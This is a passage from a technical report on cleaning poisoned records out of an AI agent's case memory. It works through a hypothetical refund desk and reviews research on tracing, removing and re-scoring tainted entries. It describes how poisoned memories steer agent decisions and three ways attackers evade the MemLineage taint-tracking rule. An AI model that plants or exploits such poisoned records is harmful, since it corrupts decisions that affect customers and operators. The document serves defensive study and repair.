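Deleting the same number of memories at random, by how often the agent retrieved them, or by a simpler contradiction test left success rates between 49% and 87%. The combination's effect clearly doesn't come from deletion alone.

It stops working abruptly as the poisoned share grows. On the questions, the audit still worked with 20% of the memory poisoned, but at 25% the attack succeeded in 40% to 70% of attempts afterwards. On the shopping task, the success rate after the audit rose from 0% with 15% poisoned to between 80% and 87% with 24%. (For DeepSeek on the questions at 20%, the paper gives 10% in one place and 0% in another.)

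This can happen with the refund desk's records. Suppose every approval of a weak hot-water claim contradicts every refusal equally. When P is the only approval against H1, H2 and H3, it has three contradictions and each refusal has one. Once D1, D2 and D3 join P, each approval still has three but each refusal has four, so the honest records look like the anomalies. The four tainted records are only 0.04% of the desk's 10,000, but they are four of the seven closest to the case, and that share probably matters more. Above the breaking point, Tan and colleagues suggest stronger measures such as a rollback.

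The results also depend heavily on α. For GPT-4o on the questions, the remaining attack success was 43% at α = 0.2, 34% at 0.4, 0% at 0.6 and 29% at 0.8. An α of 0.6 was best for every model on both tasks, but the paper doesn't describe a separate set of tasks for choosing it. An operator with a different memory wouldn't know the right value in advance and could get much worse results.

All the models are old, and both tasks used the same attack. The researchers reported attack success but not how many legitimate memories the audit removed, which an operator would want to know. The contradiction test may also find fewer contradictions in a decision memory, because two refund records about different customers can both be true. The desk would have to look for similar facts with different outcomes instead.

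The audit also needs failures that someone has observed. The refund desk could take them from its reviews of randomly sampled approvals.

### Methods from document search

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics, a similar method for tracing poisoned documents in ordinary retrieval systems. It starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. A language model reads each retrieved text and judges whether it pushes toward that answer. The software removes the texts the model flags, searches again, and repeats until it has found enough harmless texts to fill the prompt. In tests with three attacks and three collections of questions, it classified between 97.4% and 99.6% of texts correctly. If the wrong answer persists after the removal, the researchers conclude that the error didn't come from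 an attack.

The method doesn't require a replay for each record, but it would work poorly at a refund desk. Any genuine approval supports paying a similar claim, so the judging model could flag genuine approvals along with P. RAGForensics also failed to identify any of the false policies that Ahad and colleagues planted, which read like legitimate documents.

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, which relies less on what a text appears to say. It sorts the collection by similarity to the question and divides it into segments the size of a normal retrieved set. It then answers the question from one segment at a time until enough segments give an answer other than the wrong one. It scores each text in those segments on how closely it matches the question in the search, how relevant its meaning is and how much it influences the wrong answer, then uses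 clustering to separate the suspicious texts. The researchers report high accuracy throughout tests on 15 attacks and seven datasets, one with 16.7 million texts.

Changing a whole segment at once is also a quick way to test whether a group of records affects a decision. For the desk's third request, the first segment contains P, D1 and D2 and leads to a payment, while the second contains H1, H2 and H3 and gives a score of 40. This comparison detects the group effect that withholding one record at a time missed, although it doesn't show which of P, D1 and D2 came first.

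Other methods examine the record itself. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) traces a wrong answer to a document and then to the exact words that caused it. *ReplayLens* (2026) tests whether an agent is responding to the score, the label or the position of an entry in its history. At the refund desk, these methods could show whether P affects decisions through its score of 95 or through a persuasive reason. If the reason is responsible, the desk should search other records for the same wording.

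But a text search won't find every copy. Yang and colleagues used a language model to recognise rewritten versions and fragments of their planted text. D1 might share none of P's wording, since it inherited a higher score rather than text, but the log of retrieved records would still connect the two.

### Checking whether an influential record is false

A large effect on a decision doesn't prove that a record is false. A genuine precedent with a score of 95 would raise the hot-water request by the same 11.7 points as record P does. Kumar and colleagues found that their filter can remove an honest document because it contains a unique and useful fact. Removing a whole group of documents can also discard honest ones. In one example from *GuardRAG* (2026), a defence that clusters retrieved documents, a cluster contained exactly the five poisoned documents. In another, the five poisoned documents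 shared a cluster with four honest ones, and the defence removed all nine.

An employee therefore has to check the facts behind each influential record before deciding what to remove. For P, that means finding out whether the booking existed, whether the photographs or video are authentic, and who approved the claim. D1 needs a different check, because its customer may have described the shower truthfully and only the score may be false.

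## Removing the entry and everything derived from it

Suppose the employee at the refund desk has checked P and found that the booking never existed. Deleting only P would leave its three descendants in use. The table shows how the next hot-water request scores depending on how thorough the cleanup is.

| Records removed | Records the next request retrieves | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | D1 (51.7), D2 (56.9), D3 (61.4) | 55.8 | Paid |
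| P and D1 | D2 (56.9), D3 (61.4), H1 (30) | 52.2 | Paid |
| P, D1 and D2 | D3 (61.4), H1 (30), H2 (20) | 46.1 | Refused |
| P, D1, D2 and D3 | H1 (30), H2 (20), H3 (25) | 40.0 | Refused |

Only removing all four restores the clean score of 40. In the third row the verdict is right, but the score is still six points too high, and the desk would store it as a new precedent.

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) found the same problem in agents that save their own conclusions. A filter that hid revoked records prevented every unsafe action when the agents wrote nothing back, but not once an agent had acted on a revoked fact and stored its decision. The stored decision was a current record, so the filter did not hide it, and it was still in the store three agents later. Lin and colleagues describe a similar result for an agent that turns its past work into skills. Removing the harmful skills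 recovered little of the lost performance, and removing their descendants as well recovered more, but not all.

### The removal procedure

1. Freeze the store. New decisions go into a waiting area that searches don't cover, and an employee decides any hot-water claims. The nightly summary and expiry jobs also stop, because they could copy P into new guidance or delete evidence.
2. Save a snapshot of the store and the log events that mention P. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends capturing the lineage before deleting anything, so that the repair doesn't erase the evidence of what happened.
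3. Add a tombstone for P to the log, with the reason and the names of the two people who approved it. Searches now stop returning P.
4. Search the log for every record that the desk wrote with P in view, then for every record it wrote with one of those in view, and continue until a search finds nothing new.
5. Withdraw all these descendants from search together, before judging any of them.
6. Sort them into records to remove, decide again, keep, or hold for a person.
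7. Score the test requests again, in several wordings, and check that the hot-water request gets 40.
8. Block the account or write channel that P came through, check the decisions in the waiting area for tainted records in view, and reopen the store.

Suppose the desk's nightly job has already written guidance from P, D1, D2, D3 and six honest claims. The search for P in the fourth step then finds D1, D2, D3 and the guidance. Searching for each of those finds nothing new, so the list is complete.

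Ding and colleagues call the approach in the fifth step "barrier-first repair". The system withdraws every descendant as soon as its source becomes invalid, and restores a record only after it and all its predecessors have passed a check. D2 therefore can't return before D1. If the desk judged the records one at a time while the others stayed in use, D3 could influence new decisions during the review.

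The tests in the seventh step have to show that P's influence is gone, not just that P is no longer in the database. Ding and colleagues cite work in which supposedly forgotten information came back in response to indirect questions, and data left in the vector index can have the same effect. The delete command may also be faulty. When Munirathinam connected memorywire to five storage products, deleting a record by its number had no effect in one of them, Cognee, because its public interface did not reveal the numbers it assigned. In three of the five, an expiry command with no conditions matched every record. An operator should try these commands on a copy of the store first.

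### Sorting the descendants

| Group | Which records belong in it | Example | What the desk does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | The case itself is false | P | Leaves the tombstone in place |
| Decide again | The case is real, but a tainted record changed its score | D1, D2, D3 | Keeps the facts and cancels the score |
| Keep | A tainted record was in view but did not affect the score | A claim that an employee scored without seeing the precedents | Returns the record to search |
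| Hold for a person | Software can't separate the sound content from the false | The nightly guidance | Keeps it out of use until someone has reviewed it |

The desk should keep the facts of the claims behind D1, D2 and D3 when it discards the scores, because the claims are still useful as cases and it may owe some of these customers a different answer.

To decide whether a record can stay, the desk should compare its score with and without the tainted records, because the score can change even when the verdict doesn't. Suppose a strong claim with a policy reading of 90 was scored with P, H1 and H2 in view. It scored 69.2, but without P it would have scored 57.5. The desk would have paid the claim either way, but the stored score is 11.7 points too high and would raise later scores.

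The replay must also withhold all the tainted records at once. If it withheld only P, the third request would still score above 50, and D3 could look sound.

The guidance is fairly easy to repair because the original claims still exist. An employee can discard it and have the job write a new version from the six honest claims. A record that mixes true and false statements is harder to repair. For example, a forged receipt might have added one false sentence to an otherwise honest claim, and an employee would have to find that sentence and decide how much of the rest depended on it.

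### How far to follow the links

In MemLineage, Ouyang and Hou give each link from an earlier record p to a new record c a weight w between 0 and 1 for how much p influenced c. Each record also has a risk level, from 0 for trusted content to 3 for outside content. A new record takes the highest risk level among the parents whose weight is above a threshold τ:

$$\text{risk}(c)=\max_{p}\;\mathbf{1}[w(p,c)>\tau]\cdot\text{risk}(p)$$

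The bracketed term is 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. If every link in a chain is above the threshold, the risk passes along the whole chain. Ouyang and Hou use this to block risky actions, but the refund desk can use the same links to list the entry's descendants.

The simplest choice is a weight of 1 for every record in view. This finds every descendant in the log, including many that P hardly affected. In the earlier illustration, five later cases retrieved each tainted record, the desk stored 80% of its decisions, and 30% of the cases were tipped. Each record then has four stored descendants on average, which makes

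$$4+4^2+4^3=84$$

after three rounds. The expected number of tipped decisions among them is only 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.73, or about 4.4. The real list would be shorter, because one decision can retrieve several tainted records, and some of the other decisions would still have inflated scores. But deleting all 84 would destroy many sound records. It would also give a saboteur a way to do damage, by planting a record that honest decisions often retrieve and then letting the desk find it.

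Deleting a source can erase far more derived memory when the system summarises more text at a time. In a test of LinEra, a system that makes memories derived from a deleted source unreadable, Lin and colleagues deleted 1% of the turns in ten long conversations. When the system had summarised whole sessions at a time, this erased 73.0% of the derived memories, and the score for answering questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it had summarised four turns at a time, the deletion erased only 3.8%, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7. A nightly job that reads every claim of the day has the same weakness as the whole-session summaries, so the desk should have it write separate guidance for each kind of claim.

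Ouyang and Hou also tested this broad rule as a way to block actions. Treating everything in view as tainted blocked all 13 legitimate tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted content. A more precise check on the source of each detail, such as the recipient of a payment, let nine of the tasks finish and still blocked every value the attacker had supplied.

Weighting the links by influence makes the list shorter but can miss real descendants. One of MemLineage's options is to have a second language model estimate each weight. Ouyang and Hou tested the rule with invented weights that started at 0.9 and shrank by 30% at each step, as they might if the judging model became less certain. The fifth link then has a weight of

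$$0.9\times0.7^4\approx0.22$$

With a threshold of 0.3, the rule catches a three-link chain but misses a five-link chain. An operator who tested only a single link would think the threshold was safe.

Records that each have a small effect on a later score can also have a large effect together. Suppose the desk had deleted only P, paid the fourth request with a score of 55.8 and stored it as D4. The desk would naturally measure a record's influence by withholding it, letting the next most similar record take its place, and checking how much the score changes. Withholding D1, D2 or D3 lowers D4's score by 3.6, 4.5 or 5.2 points, respectively. If the desk followed only links worth at least six points, it would miss D4, although the three records together raised D4's score by 15.8 points.

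When no parent is above the threshold, MemLineage labels the new record as trusted. Ouyang and Hou tried three ways to exploit this: leaving out the link to the untrusted parent, surrounding that parent with trusted ones to lower its weight, and using a long chain. All three worked with the default settings. Stricter settings stopped them, but the one that distrusted records without a recorded parent also blocked one of four legitimate tasks. In a cleanup, the desk should review any record from the affected period that has no recorded parents, because a logging fault may have caused the missing links.

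The desk can combine the two approaches by withdrawing every precedent made with a tainted record in view, then using replay to decide which to remove permanently. Working without 84 precedents for a few days is inconvenient, but the desk can restore the sound ones afterward.

### How well existing tools repair a poisoned memory

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could clean their own memory. Each of the 310 cases exposed an agent to malicious content during an ordinary task. If the content entered its memory, the researchers asked the agent to repair a copy of that memory. Every repair request used the same neutral prompt, which did not identify the malicious content. The researchers ran the cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model.

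On average, the agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases. They kept all the benign memories they were supposed to keep in 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. In 30.2% of cases, the agent removed or neutralised the malicious content but also lost benign memories it should have kept. An operator who checked only that the malicious content was gone would have counted those cases as successes.

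The share of fully successful repairs ranged from 21.2% to 93.3%, and both extremes occurred with the memory system A-MEM. With A-MEM and GPT-5.5, the rate was 93.3% in the agent OpenClaw but 24.0% in Hermes. A system that resists attacks better isn't necessarily easier to repair. With OpenClaw and GPT-5.5, replacing the built-in memory with Mem0-Graph lowered the attack's overall success rate from 57.1% to 41.0%, while the repair rate stayed at about 87%.

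The researchers ran each case only once per combination. A language model judged most of the results, and its labels matched those of two human annotators in about 91% of a sample. The results show how well agents clean up when asked, so a procedure that follows a complete lineage log could do considerably better.

Munirathinam's PurgeBench compares recovery procedures on a memory with 30 planted entries. It divides them into five classes: direct, laundered, dormant, procedural and entangled. An entangled entry is an instruction inside an otherwise honest record from a trusted source. The benchmark measures the share of poison a procedure removes (E), the share of useful memory it retains (U), and how well the store resists the poison's return (R):

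$$\text{completeness}=\frac{2EU}{E+U}\times R$$

The fraction is the harmonic mean of E and U, so it is low if either is low. A procedure with E = 0.80, U = 0.95 and R = 0.90 has a harmonic mean of 1.52/1.75, or 0.869, and a completeness of 0.869 × 0.90, or 0.78. Doing nothing gives an E of 0 and wiping the store gives a U of 0, so both have a completeness of zero.

The best of the seven procedures purged every entry from an untrusted source and scored 0.64. A procedure based on OWASP's content detectors scored 0.036, because the detectors look for typical injection phrases and leaked secrets, while the planted entries were plausible false statements. No automatic method short of a wipe removed any of the entangled entries, since deleting one also deletes the legitimate fact entangled with it. The recovery tool in memorywire sets aside suspicious entries from trusted sources for a person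 to review. It can also preview a purge, and by default the operator can undo the purge afterward.

Munirathinam built both the benchmark and the tool, and the winning procedure uses the tool's own record of sources. With only 30 planted entries, the exact scores don't mean much, but the gap between 0.64 and 0.036 is large, and the reason for it is consistent with the earlier evidence on content filters.

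At the refund desk, purging by source would remove only some of the affected records. P came through the same claim form as every honest claim, so the desk would have to purge by customer account. That would find P and anything else from the same person, but it would miss D1, D2 and D3, which belong to other customers and are connected to P only by the lineage links.

Motwani tested retraction with and without those links. At the end of each simulated run, she retracted every document that had contained a planted item. In the version without provenance, between 67% and 93% of the planted items that the models had saved were still in memory, depending on the model, because the models had rewritten them as their own notes and nothing connected the notes to the documents. Newer values had already replaced the rest. In the version that labelled each memory with its sources, no planted items remained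 for any model.

That perfect result may have come with a loss of legitimate facts, which Motwani did not measure. Her system assigned labels by session, so retracting a malicious document would also remove legitimate facts that the model had noted later in the same session. This kind of loss was very common in MemSecBench.

### Lowering a record's weight instead of removing it

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes DREAM, a repair method that leaves suspicious records in the store but makes searches less likely to return them. Each record has a weight w between 0 and 1, and its search score is w times its cosine similarity to the request.

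DREAM repeatedly adds a little random noise to every record's vector. It then calculates a stability score from how similar the vector remains to the original and how clearly it still differs from the average vector in the store. It flags records whose stability is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the mean and lowers their weights:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w\,e^{-\lambda},\qquad \lambda=\lambda_0(1+ks)(1-c)$$

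Here s is the suspicion that has built up against the record, and c measures how much it has contributed to successful tasks. The constants λ₀ and k set how fast the weight falls. For their medical agent, the researchers used λ₀ = 0.4 and k = 10. With s = 0.5 and c = 0, λ is 2.4, and one step lowers a weight of 1 to 0.09. If this happened to P, its search score for the first hot-water request would fall from 0.86 to 0.08, below H3's 0.84.

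The table shows the results with GPT-5.4-mini, in percent. The eICU and MIMIC-III tasks use hospital records, and StrategyQA consists of general questions.

| Attack and task | Attack success without DREAM | With DREAM | Accuracy without DREAM | With DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, eICU | 100.0 | 2.1 | 70.8 | 85.0 |
| AgentPoison, MIMIC-III | 100.0 | 0.0 | 54.6 | 62.3 |
| AgentPoison, StrategyQA | 60.0 | 0.0 | 26.2 | 61.2 |
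| MINJA, eICU | 90.7 | 1.6 | 69.5 | 77.0 |
| MINJA, MIMIC-III | 63.4 | 0.0 | 44.2 | 49.1 |
| MINJA, StrategyQA | 90.8 | 12.0 | 28.5 | 58.4 |

With Claude Haiku 4.5, no attack succeeded more than 3.7% of the time after the repair. DREAM also allowed fewer successful attacks than four other defences on the eICU task as the number of poisoned records increased from 4 to 64.

The results were weaker for general questions with a different retriever, REALM. The attack rarely achieved its final goal, but by the paper's measure it still affected the reasoning step in 34% of cases with GPT-5.4-mini and 75% with Claude. Accuracy with GPT-5.4-mini was 36.5%, lower than with any of the other four defences. DREAM can also be sensitive to its settings. Raising k from 15 to 25 for the question-answering agent cut its accuracy from 61.2% to 32.4%, and an operator without known answers to check against might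 not notice the drop.

A more serious problem is that the noise test can't detect a changed outcome in a decision memory if the desk computes each vector from the facts of a case, as CaseLaw does. Changing a recorded outcome from 25 to 95 leaves the vector the same. The usefulness measure c might even protect P, because the desk could count an undeserved refund as a success. The threshold is also relative, so DREAM can flag honest records in a clean store. If the stability scores followed a bell curve, about a fifth of all records would fall below the threshold on each pass.

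Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew how the noise test works could try to design records that pass it, but they consider this unlikely under the usual assumptions about attackers. The refund desk could still use the weights without the test, by setting the weight of each withdrawn descendant to zero and restoring the weight if the record passes review.

### Surgical removal, rollback or a full wipe

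The methods described so far remove only the poisoned entry and the tainted records derived from it. *Selective Revocation and Replay*, a paper on recovery after an attack, has the same aim. It assumes that someone has already identified the suspicious records, and it tries to remove their influence without deleting the honest ones.

A rollback returns the whole store to an earlier state. If P entered a month ago and the desk has stored 1,000 records since, a rollback to the day before removes P, D1, D2 and D3 along with 996 others. It restores the score of 40 and, because it doesn't depend on lineage, also removes descendants missing from the log. But it undoes every correction from that month. If an employee had changed a mistyped 80 back to 20, the 80 would return, and so would any personal data that the desk had erased at a customer's request.

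Lin and colleagues therefore define a rollback as the old state with all current deletions and access limits applied, and leave the audit history unchanged. The desk should likewise apply its corrections and tombstones to the old state. It can then restore the later records that were created with nothing tainted in view. If the lineage is complete, the result is the same as that of surgical removal. Neither method recovers money the desk has already paid out.

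A full wipe is the most certain way to remove the poison, but it doesn't restore the score of 40. With no records to retrieve, the hot-water request scores 55 on the policy alone, and the desk pays. After a wipe, employees would have to decide close calls until the desk had enough confirmed precedents again.

The best choice depends on how much of the relevant memory is poisoned, whether the desk knows when the first bad record entered, and how complete the lineage is.

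| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| Complete lineage, and few of the similar records are tainted | Surgical removal |
| Gaps in the lineage, or many tainted records, and a known time of entry | Rollback to before that time, then return later records after a check |
| Gaps in the lineage and an unknown time of entry | Withdraw every record of the affected kind that nobody has confirmed independently |
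| No reliable lineage or confirmations, and no limit to where the poison may have spread | Full wipe, then rebuild from cases that employees have checked |

No study has established an exact cut-off for "many", but MemAudit's search for false records broke down when about a quarter of the memory was poisoned. The desk should measure the share among records of the same kind, not across the whole store. It can also compare the number of descendants with the number of records written since P entered. If 900 of 1,000 later records descend from P, surgical removal keeps only 100 of them, and a rollback is simpler.

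The time of entry is the moment P was stored, which may be weeks before the first wrong payment, so rolling back only to the day before that payment could leave P in place. If the log doesn't show when P was stored, the desk can load older snapshots one at a time and score the hot-water request against each. The newest snapshot that gives 40 is a reasonable starting point, but the desk still has to test it with other kinds of claim, because the attacker may have planted records affecting those claims earlier.

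## Rebuilding the index and re-scoring affected decisions

Whichever removal method the refund desk chooses, its log will contain tombstones that cancel P and the scores of D1, D2 and D3. But searches run on the index, which may still hold all four vectors and old copies of their scores. The desk has already paid three customers based on those scores.

### An index the desk can throw away

If software computes the records from the log and the index from the records, the desk can reproduce both at any time, with or without a particular record. Programmers call this design event sourcing. The system stores every change as an event and works out its present state by applying the events in order. Databases have long recovered from crashes in a similar way, by replaying a log onto an older copy. For a log of n events,

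$$\text{records}=\text{replay}(e_1,\dots,e_n),\qquad \text{index}=\text{build}\big(\text{embed}_v(\text{records})\big)$$

where v is the version of the embedding model. A tombstone is one more event, so after adding it the desk runs the same computation and gets a store without P.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent runtime from Amazon built on this principle. Each agent has an append-only log of its messages, tool calls and results. The language model's view is a pure function of that log, so the same records always give the same view. To rewind an agent, the runtime adds a record that retracts those after the chosen point, then recomputes the view. It uses the same computation to resume an agent or start a copy of it from an earlier point.

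L3M's rewind discards everything after the chosen point, so it corresponds to a rollback, not to removing only the bad records. The log also doesn't exactly reproduce each request to the model, because L3M adds short model-specific notes that it doesn't store. A decision memory has the same problem if nobody recorded the embedding model's version.

This kind of replay reads the logged scores and never calls the scoring model, so any record not covered by a tombstone stays unchanged. If the desk cancelled only P, the rebuilt store would still contain D1, D2 and D3 with their old scores, and the next hot-water request would still score 55.8.

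If an intruder had inserted a record directly into the index, bypassing the log, a rebuild would drop it even if nobody knew it was there. Comparing the identifiers in the old and new indexes would then reveal it. P came through the normal claim form and has a log event, so it needs a tombstone.

### What a deletion leaves behind

Many vector databases use a graph index. In HNSW, a widely used design, each vector links to a few similar ones. A search starts at an entry point and keeps moving to vectors closer to the request. Each vector stores only its outgoing links, so it's hard to find the vectors that link to P. Removing P properly means finding them and giving them new links.

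Databases therefore often just mark a vector as deleted and skip it in the results. Qdrant, one such database, permanently removes marked records when it rebuilds the segment of the store that holds them, according to its documentation page *Optimizer*. In the example settings, a cleanup starts only when more than 20% of a segment is marked. If the desk's 10,000 records were all in one segment, four deletions would be 0.04% of it, and the cleanup wouldn't start until the desk had deleted more than 2,000. A rebuild for another reason might remove P sooner. In its own benchmark, Qdrant recommends raising the threshold if disk space allows, because cleanups slow down searches. A higher threshold also keeps deleted data on disk for longer.

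Vectors marked as deleted still take up search effort. *MERIT* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a search keeps a limited list of candidates, and each deleted vector it examines leaves less room for live ones. In the paper's tests, after half of one million vectors were deleted, the share of true nearest neighbours that searches found fell from 99.6% to 98.8% with one repair method and rose from 99.5% to 99.8% with another.

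Reusing the space of a deleted vector can cause a different fault. *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) found that when a new vector takes a deleted one's place, some neighbours can lose their last incoming link, so they stay in the store but searches can't reach them. The researchers deleted and reinserted a random 5% of a standard dataset 3,000 times, after which between 3% and 4% of the vectors were unreachable and recall had fallen by about 3%. Making the search more thorough did not help. *FreshDiskANN* (2021) reports a steady decline in recall in three kinds of graph index over 20 such cycles.

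These experiments involve far more deletion than a cleanup at the refund desk would. Xiao and colleagues replaced 5% of the dataset in each of 3,000 rounds, the equivalent of replacing all of it 150 times. Deleting four records would have a negligible effect on average recall. Where the damage falls matters more, because P's neighbours in the graph are probably the honest hot-water records. If H3 lost its last incoming link when a new record took P's place, the desk would lose one of the precedents it was trying to restore.

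The main index is also only one of the places where P may remain. Lin and colleagues list raw logs, summaries, derived lessons and shared stores among the others. The desk should check at least these:

| Place | What may remain | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas of the index | P, if a copy missed the deletion | Rebuild or replace every copy, then search each one |
| Caches of search results or prompts | A ready-made answer that includes P | Empty them at the switch |
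| Running agent sessions | P's text, or conclusions drawn from it | End the sessions and start new ones |
| Snapshots and backups | The whole store as it was | Apply the current tombstones after any restore |
| Summaries and guidance | P's effect, without its identifier | Write them again from sound records |

*Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows why running sessions belong on the list. The researchers gave agents a piece of information and tried to make them forget it later in the same session. Deleting the stored memory changed nothing, and the agents still revealed the information in 86% to 100% of episodes. In another test, the researchers removed the original text but left the agent's own summary. The agent acted on a withdrawn preference in 80% of episodes without ever stating it, so searching its output for the deleted words would have found nothing.

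### The rebuild in order

1. Fix a log position, for example event 48,200. Everyone involved can then work out what the new store should contain.
2. Replay the log up to that position and apply every tombstone and correction, including later ones. The result is a list of records with their identifiers and current scores.
3. Embed the records with the version of the embedding model that the old index used. Vectors from different models aren't comparable, so the desk must embed every record again if that version is no longer available. An upgrade that can wait should be a separate rebuild, since it would change the results of honest searches and make the repair harder to test.
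4. Build the new index beside the old one, preferably on a different machine. During this time, employees decide hot-water claims, and other new decisions wait outside the searchable store.
5. Run the acceptance tests on the new index.
6. Apply the log events that arrived after position 48,200, repeat the tests for removed identifiers, and switch all searches to the new index at once. Empty the caches and restart the agents.
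7. Destroy the old index and its replicas. Any copy the desk keeps as evidence should be somewhere that no search can reach.

Operators often keep an old index for a few days in case the new one fails, but restoring it here would bring P back. A safer fallback is to send close calls to employees until the new index works.

### Time and cost for a million records

The refund desk has only 10,000 records, but a larger operator might have a million. The estimates below are published measurements scaled in proportion to the number of records, which is only roughly accurate for building a graph.

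| Step | Measurement | Estimate for one million |
|---|---|---|
| Embed and store records one at a time on an ordinary processor | 37.8 ms per short record | 10.5 hours |
| Load existing vectors into a new index | 70 to 316 seconds for 1.76 million | 40 seconds to 3 minutes |
| Finish building the index | 284 to 3,602 seconds for 1.76 million | 3 to 34 minutes |
| Disk space for the second set of vectors | 1,024 numbers of 4 bytes each | 4.1 GB |

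The first measurement comes from Munirathinam, who used a small embedding model. Longer records or a larger model would take more time, but ten parallel workers could cut the 10.5 hours to about one. The loading and building times come from Qdrant's benchmark, which ran on one machine with 14 processor cores. The fastest build used many small segments, and the slowest used a single large one. Some builds made searches much slower. In one test, the median search took 780 milliseconds during the build and 4.3 milliseconds afterwards, which is a good reason to build on a separate machine.

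A commercial embedding service charges by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. With N records of t tokens each and a price of c dollars per million tokens,

$$\text{cost}=\frac{N\,t\,c}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Re-embedding a million records of 300 tokens each would cost $30 at an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens. The desk can avoid most of this cost by storing each vector with the model version and a hash of the record's text. Removing the poisoned record P doesn't change the text of any other record, so the other stored vectors remain valid and the rebuild takes minutes. Reusing them is unsafe if an intruder could have altered them.

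### When deleting in place is enough

Deleting in place is much faster. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the slowest of three existing methods took about one millisecond per vector, so removing a thousand would take about a second. Deleting P and its three descendants in place is enough if the desk knows all four identifiers, the log accounts for every entry in the index, and later searches confirm that the four are gone. The desk still has to update the replicas, caches and summaries.

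A rebuild is better if someone had direct access to the database, if the deletions affect a large share of one kind of case, or if the database can't delete a record by a stable identifier. It is also simpler when the law requires the desk to physically erase data but the database only marks it as deleted. Munirathinam's memorywire, for example, only hides a deleted record unless the operator asks for a hard delete.

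A small store may not need a graph index. With graph indexing switched off, Qdrant took a median of 257 milliseconds to compare a request with all 1.76 million vectors. At that rate, searching 10,000 records would take about 1.5 milliseconds, far less than the seconds a language model may need to score a claim. An exact search also has no links to break and never misses a similar record.

### Re-running only what changed

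A clean index corrects future scores but doesn't change past decisions. More than a decade ago, computer-security researchers worked on the similar problem of repairing a computer after a break-in without losing its users' later work.

*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues) describes Retro, a 2010 system for Linux that records which programs read and wrote which files. After an administrator identifies the attacker's first action, Retro restores the affected files to an earlier state and reruns the legitimate programs that had used them, skipping any whose inputs are unchanged. In one test, where an attacker had changed a password, checking for changed inputs reduced the number of repaired programs, function calls and files from 724 to 7. Retro recovered from all ten attacks tested, six of them without user help.

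Retro's logging slowed programs down by 35% to 127% and produced 4 to 150 GB of logs a day. A refund desk needs to record only a few searches per claim, so its logging should cause far less slowdown and take up far less storage.

In *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications*, Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2011) extended the method to websites with a system called Warp. They tested it on a wiki with simulated users. The table compares the server's original running time with the repair time.

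| Attack | Users | Page visits Warp re-ran | Original time | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious script in a link, victims at the end | 100 | 14 of 1,011 | 180 s | 18 s |
| Same attack, victims at the start | 100 | 14 of 1,011 | 178 s | 67 s |
| Same attack, larger site, victims at the end | 5,000 | 14 of 50,011 | 8,862 s | 48 s |
| Invisible page that captures clicks | 100 | 1,011 of 1,011 | 174 s | 1,752 s |

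When few actions depended on the attack, repair was much faster than re-running everything, even on the larger site. An early attack took longer to repair because more of the later database queries needed checking. In the last case, Warp had to re-run everything and took ten times as long as the original work. Chandra and colleagues blame much of this on their unoptimised code, but the case shows that selective re-execution saves no time once an attack has affected everything.

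The read log serves the same purpose at the refund desk. *Forgetting Without Restarting* proves that removing something from a running session requires recomputing every later step, because each step may depend on everything before it. But a decision in a case memory depends only on the records the model received. If the desk has made 1,000 decisions since P arrived, it needs to re-score only those for which the model received P, a descendant of P or the tainted guidance.

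### Re-scoring the three claims

The list of decisions to re-score should include those that the desk never stored as precedents, since the customers in those cases also received a verdict. The desk then re-scores the cases from oldest to newest, using the policy in force at the time of each decision and the records that existed then, except the removed ones. It saves each corrected score in a separate working copy before moving to the next case.

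| Request | Original score | Records on re-scoring | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 51.7, paid | H1 (30), H2 (20), H3 (25) | 40.0, refused |
| Second | 56.9, paid | First request (40.0), H1 (30), H2 (20) | 42.5, refused |
| Third | 61.4, paid | First (40.0), second (42.5), H1 (30) | 46.3, refused |

These are the scores the desk would have given if P had never existed. The order is essential because each new score depends on the corrected scores before it.

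The corrected scores are still the desk's own output. If all three went straight back into the searchable store, later scores would drift upward as they do without an attack, and the desk would soon start paying again. The desk should keep the corrected decisions in quarantine until an employee confirms them. Until then, new requests retrieve H1, H2 and H3 and score 40.

The read log can miss a few cases if the desk embeds the stated reason as well as the facts. A corrected decision then has a new reason and a new vector, so a later request that never retrieved the old version might retrieve the new one. Warp handles this by repeating any database query that a repair might affect and re-running a page only if the result differs. The desk can likewise repeat the searches for later hot-water claims, which takes little compute, and call the model only for claims whose retrieved records have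 changed.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tested selective replay on language-model agents. Their software takes a list of faulty memories, follows recorded dependencies to everything that used them, and re-runs the affected steps needed for the final answer in their original order. On 150 constructed cases, it corrected the answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a repair directed by a language model, and used 41.8% fewer model calls. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the failure came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the other method. Re-running only the steps the current answer needs seems to leave more errors in memory that can affect later answers.

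Their rule keeps a step if at least one sound source supports it, which would also be wrong for scores. D1's inputs included two honest records, so the rule would keep D1 even though P had raised its score by 11.7 points. The rule suits a factual claim with an independent source, but a score combines all its sources, so one false source is enough to change it.

### Changed verdicts and ordinary variation

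With a real language model, re-scoring will also change some verdicts by chance. Suppose a model approves a certain kind of request 80% of the time, whichever records it sees. If the desk had paid 84 such requests and re-scored each one once, the model would refuse about 17 of them, whether or not P was in the index.

Warp reduces this problem by recording values such as random numbers and reusing them in the replay. Even so, Chandra and colleagues promise only one of the possible repaired states, which may differ from the original in ways unrelated to the attack. An operator that uses a commercial language model often can't hold the randomness constant, so it has to repeat the runs.

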